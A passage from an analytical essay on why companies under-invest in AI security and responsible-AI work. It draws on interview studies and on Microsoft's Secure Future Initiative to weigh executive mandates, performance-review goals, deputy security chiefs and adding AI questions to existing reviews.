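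An earlier study gives more reason to blame incentives. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, before generative AI products were common. Eleven of them did their responsible-AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. Several organisations set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were close to release. Those organisations already had employees with the knowledge, but had not been paying them to use it.

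Organisations most often acted only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity. OpenAI's decision to move staff to security and safety after the Hugging Face breach fits that pattern. Some of Rakova's interviewees raised the risk of bad publicity in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews and five workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. When one designer tried to schedule a second workshop on fairness, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already got the answer last time. Treating one workshop as enough would be particularly harmful in AI security, because an attack that failed last month can work against a new model.

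### Do security staff face the same obstacles?

Security staff usually have more authority than ethics staff. When one of Ali's interviewees recommended fairness tests, engineers asked what score they had to reach, perhaps 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. Security engineers can use a bug bar to answer that question for most ordinary flaws. Many also have repair deadlines and a required review before release, and at AWS the reviewer can refuse. Launch pressure should therefore distort their work less than it does the work of ethics staff, though this varies between companies. GitLab, for example, doesn't hold up releases for its security reviews.

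AI reduces this advantage, because a company may not have agreed how often an attack can succeed before someone has to act. If the best fix removes a useful feature, the product manager will also want a say. An engineer in this position has more in common with a fairness specialist than with a colleague reporting an SQL injection.

Reporting a conventional security flaw doesn't guarantee that leaders will listen either. The testers in the weather case had broken into a back-end system, which any security department would recognise as serious, and the leaders still stopped them. The testers' low status may have mattered more than the kind of flaw they found. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. An expert team of contractors or interns may find more flaws than people who can already delay a release, but get fewer of them repaired.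 This is a fairly good argument for giving AI tests to people with that authority, whether they belong to an existing security team or a central group.

### Orders from the top

An executive mandate is meant to settle in advance whether safety or speed comes first. Microsoft started its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. A US government review board later criticised the company for avoidable security errors, and in 2024 chief executive Satya Nadella told staff to put security "above all else", as TechRadar's *Microsoft makes security a ‘core priority’ for all employees* reported. An engineer who wants to delay the email assistant can quote that instruction to a manager, who then has to explain why the launch should come first.

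A mandate can also free up people. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) says the company devoted the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months to its Secure Future Initiative, and calls the initiative the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected a similar claim in 2024 because Microsoft had not halted development of its main software, which it had done in 2002.

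Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the initiative's objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made "significant progress". Login methods that resist phishing protected 99.97% of the company's combinations of user and device. These improvements matter for AI products too, because an attacker with a stolen employee account doesn't need to trick the AI assistant. But Microsoft grades its own progress, and none of these figures measures how well its AI products resist attack.

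Mandates encourage box-ticking when executives want a percentage for every goal. Protected logins and agents tested for prompt injection are both fairly easy to count, but a count of tested agents would not distinguish a three-trial test from a thorough one.

A security mandate also competes with other mandates. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Workers Feel Better About Their Jobs But Worse About Their Managers* (2026) quotes Nadella warning that Microsoft "can't afford to be slow" in AI, and reports that he personally reviews AI performance figures every week. Employees told to prioritise both security and AI progress will probably pay more attention to AI progress because their boss checks it.

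### Security goals in reviews and pay

One of Ali's interviewees was once advised that everything would change if the chief executive made ethics one of the company's main targets. Microsoft tried something close to this for security. In August 2024 it gave every employee a "Security Core Priority", a goal to discuss in regular performance reviews. Managers were to treat it as "a key input" in deciding rewards, so neglecting security could affect promotions, raises and bonuses, according to The Verge Today's *Microsoft security performance reviews employees top priority*. Microsoft also linked executives' pay to security performance.

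Such a goal changes the incentives of the manager with the launch bonus, at least if it counts about as much as the bonus. It also lets employees get credit for work that Rakova's volunteers struggled to fit into their evaluations.

In April 2025, Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* reported that every employee had the security goal. Microsoft had apparently dropped it by the end of that year. Digitpatrox, republishing an article from The Verge, reported that Microsoft had removed the companywide priorities for security and diversity from its performance reviews. Telecomlive's *Microsoft quietly make big changes to its employee performance reviews* adds that employees no longer had to answer set questions about their contribution to either. Microsoft confirmed the diversity change, according to People Matters' *Microsoft updates policy, removes DEI from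 required employee assessment areas*, but the report that it dropped the security priority relies on unnamed sources.

In the summary of its July 2026 report, Microsoft mentions "strengthening performance expectations" as part of its security culture but doesn't say whether reviews still include a security goal for everyone. Managers may well still set such goals for particular jobs. If the reports are right, the universal goal lasted little more than a year, hardly long enough to affect a product from design to release.

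Microsoft hasn't published a comparison that would show what the goal achieved. LatestLY's *Microsoft HR Chief Amy Coleman Promises Greater Transparency Amid Employee Concerns* reported that 88% of respondents to a June 2026 staff survey answered favourably about prioritising security, one of the highest results. That suggests attitudes didn't collapse after the reported change. But 29% of employees didn't respond, and people who sincerely value security can still release a product with a known flaw.

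A personal goal is also easy to meet with little effort. Someone on the email assistant's team could choose to complete a course on prompt injection and finish it in an afternoon. A goal of reducing the number of successful attacks would be worse, because it would reward teams for testing less. Managers could instead ask how quickly the team fixed serious findings and whether it reported them promptly, though they would need the security staff's help to check the answers.

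Rewards for other work can outweigh a security goal. Mint's *Microsoft overhauls Azure compensation model* reports that Microsoft's cloud division will give extra stock to its highest-rated employees, and that the executive who announced the change cited intense competition in AI. Larger rewards give employees more reason to do whatever the ratings measure. If managers give the best ratings for shipping AI features on time, an employee who asks for a delay will risk losing more stock under the new scheme.

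### A deputy security chief for AI

A former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would speak up for a team that was getting in the way of a launch. In 2024 Microsoft created a group of senior people whose job includes speaking up for security. It named 13 deputy CISOs for areas such as Azure, Microsoft 365, gaming and AI, and set up a Cybersecurity Governance Council, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The deputy CISO for AI, Yonatan Zunger, is a corporate vice president. In *How to deploy AI safely*, he describes his day job as thinking about everything that can go wrong with AI.

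According to SecurityWeek, the deputies advise the leaders of each business about their responsibilities and help give top management a company-wide view. The council sets priorities for the Secure Future Initiative and decides what security architecture the company needs. A red teamer who meets resistance to a finding could therefore take it to a deputy of similar rank to the executive who wants to launch. The deputies also give staff a constant point of contact when their own team is reorganised.

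By April 2025, all 14 deputies had listed and ranked the risks in their areas. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) says the company now uses the deputies and a central risk register to hold people accountable. These are signs that the structure is working as an administrative system. Microsoft doesn't give the number of AI releases that a deputy delayed or changed, which would be better evidence.

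A risk register can become a form of decoupling. Someone records that the email assistant can send files on a stranger's instructions, an executive accepts the risk, and the assistant can still do so. Accepting a risk can be legitimate, because a company can't remove every one. But it becomes a formality if nobody has to give a reason, set a review date or say who will bear any loss.

Dividing responsibility can also cause confusion. The email assistant would be both an AI product and part of an office suite, so two deputies could be responsible for it, and the company has to say which of them decides.

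### Adding AI questions to existing reviews

The easiest remedy is to add the new method to a process teams already follow. A data scientist in Deng and colleagues' study had designed a checklist for racial bias, but the company rejected it several times. Its privacy team already had a ten-question assessment that every product team had to complete before launching an AI feature. The data scientist and a teammate found allies on the privacy team and added fairness questions to the assessment. They no longer had to persuade anyone to fill it in, and people from other teams began asking to work on fairness.

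Four participants described using compulsory privacy procedures in this way, which Deng and colleagues call "piggybacking". Piggybacking doesn't change the rewards for launching on time, but it makes the AI check harder to skip because the team would have to skip the whole privacy assessment. The evidence is limited to the participants' own accounts, with no count of products that changed as a result. The data scientist doubted that the arrangement could last without more resources from senior management, and wanted a separate fairness assessment eventually.

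AI security should be easier to add than fairness because most large companies already require some form of security review, and the review's questions about attackers, access and data apply to the email assistant. The reviewers still need enough training to judge the answers. For example, a privacy lawyer who reads that an agent "processes external content" may see no reason to block the agent.

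This remedy usually fails when reviewers ask questions such as "Have you considered prompt injection?", which any team can answer with a yes. Factual questions, like those in Microsoft's pre-release review, are harder to answer without doing the work. Some companies might prefer a score. A product manager told Deng and colleagues that rating products from 1 to 10 worked because engineers "just don't like low scores", but other participants worried that numbers hid important detail.

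Teams may also leave a launch form until the final week. A company would do better to move the questions about permissions and outside text to the design review and keep the launch form for test results.
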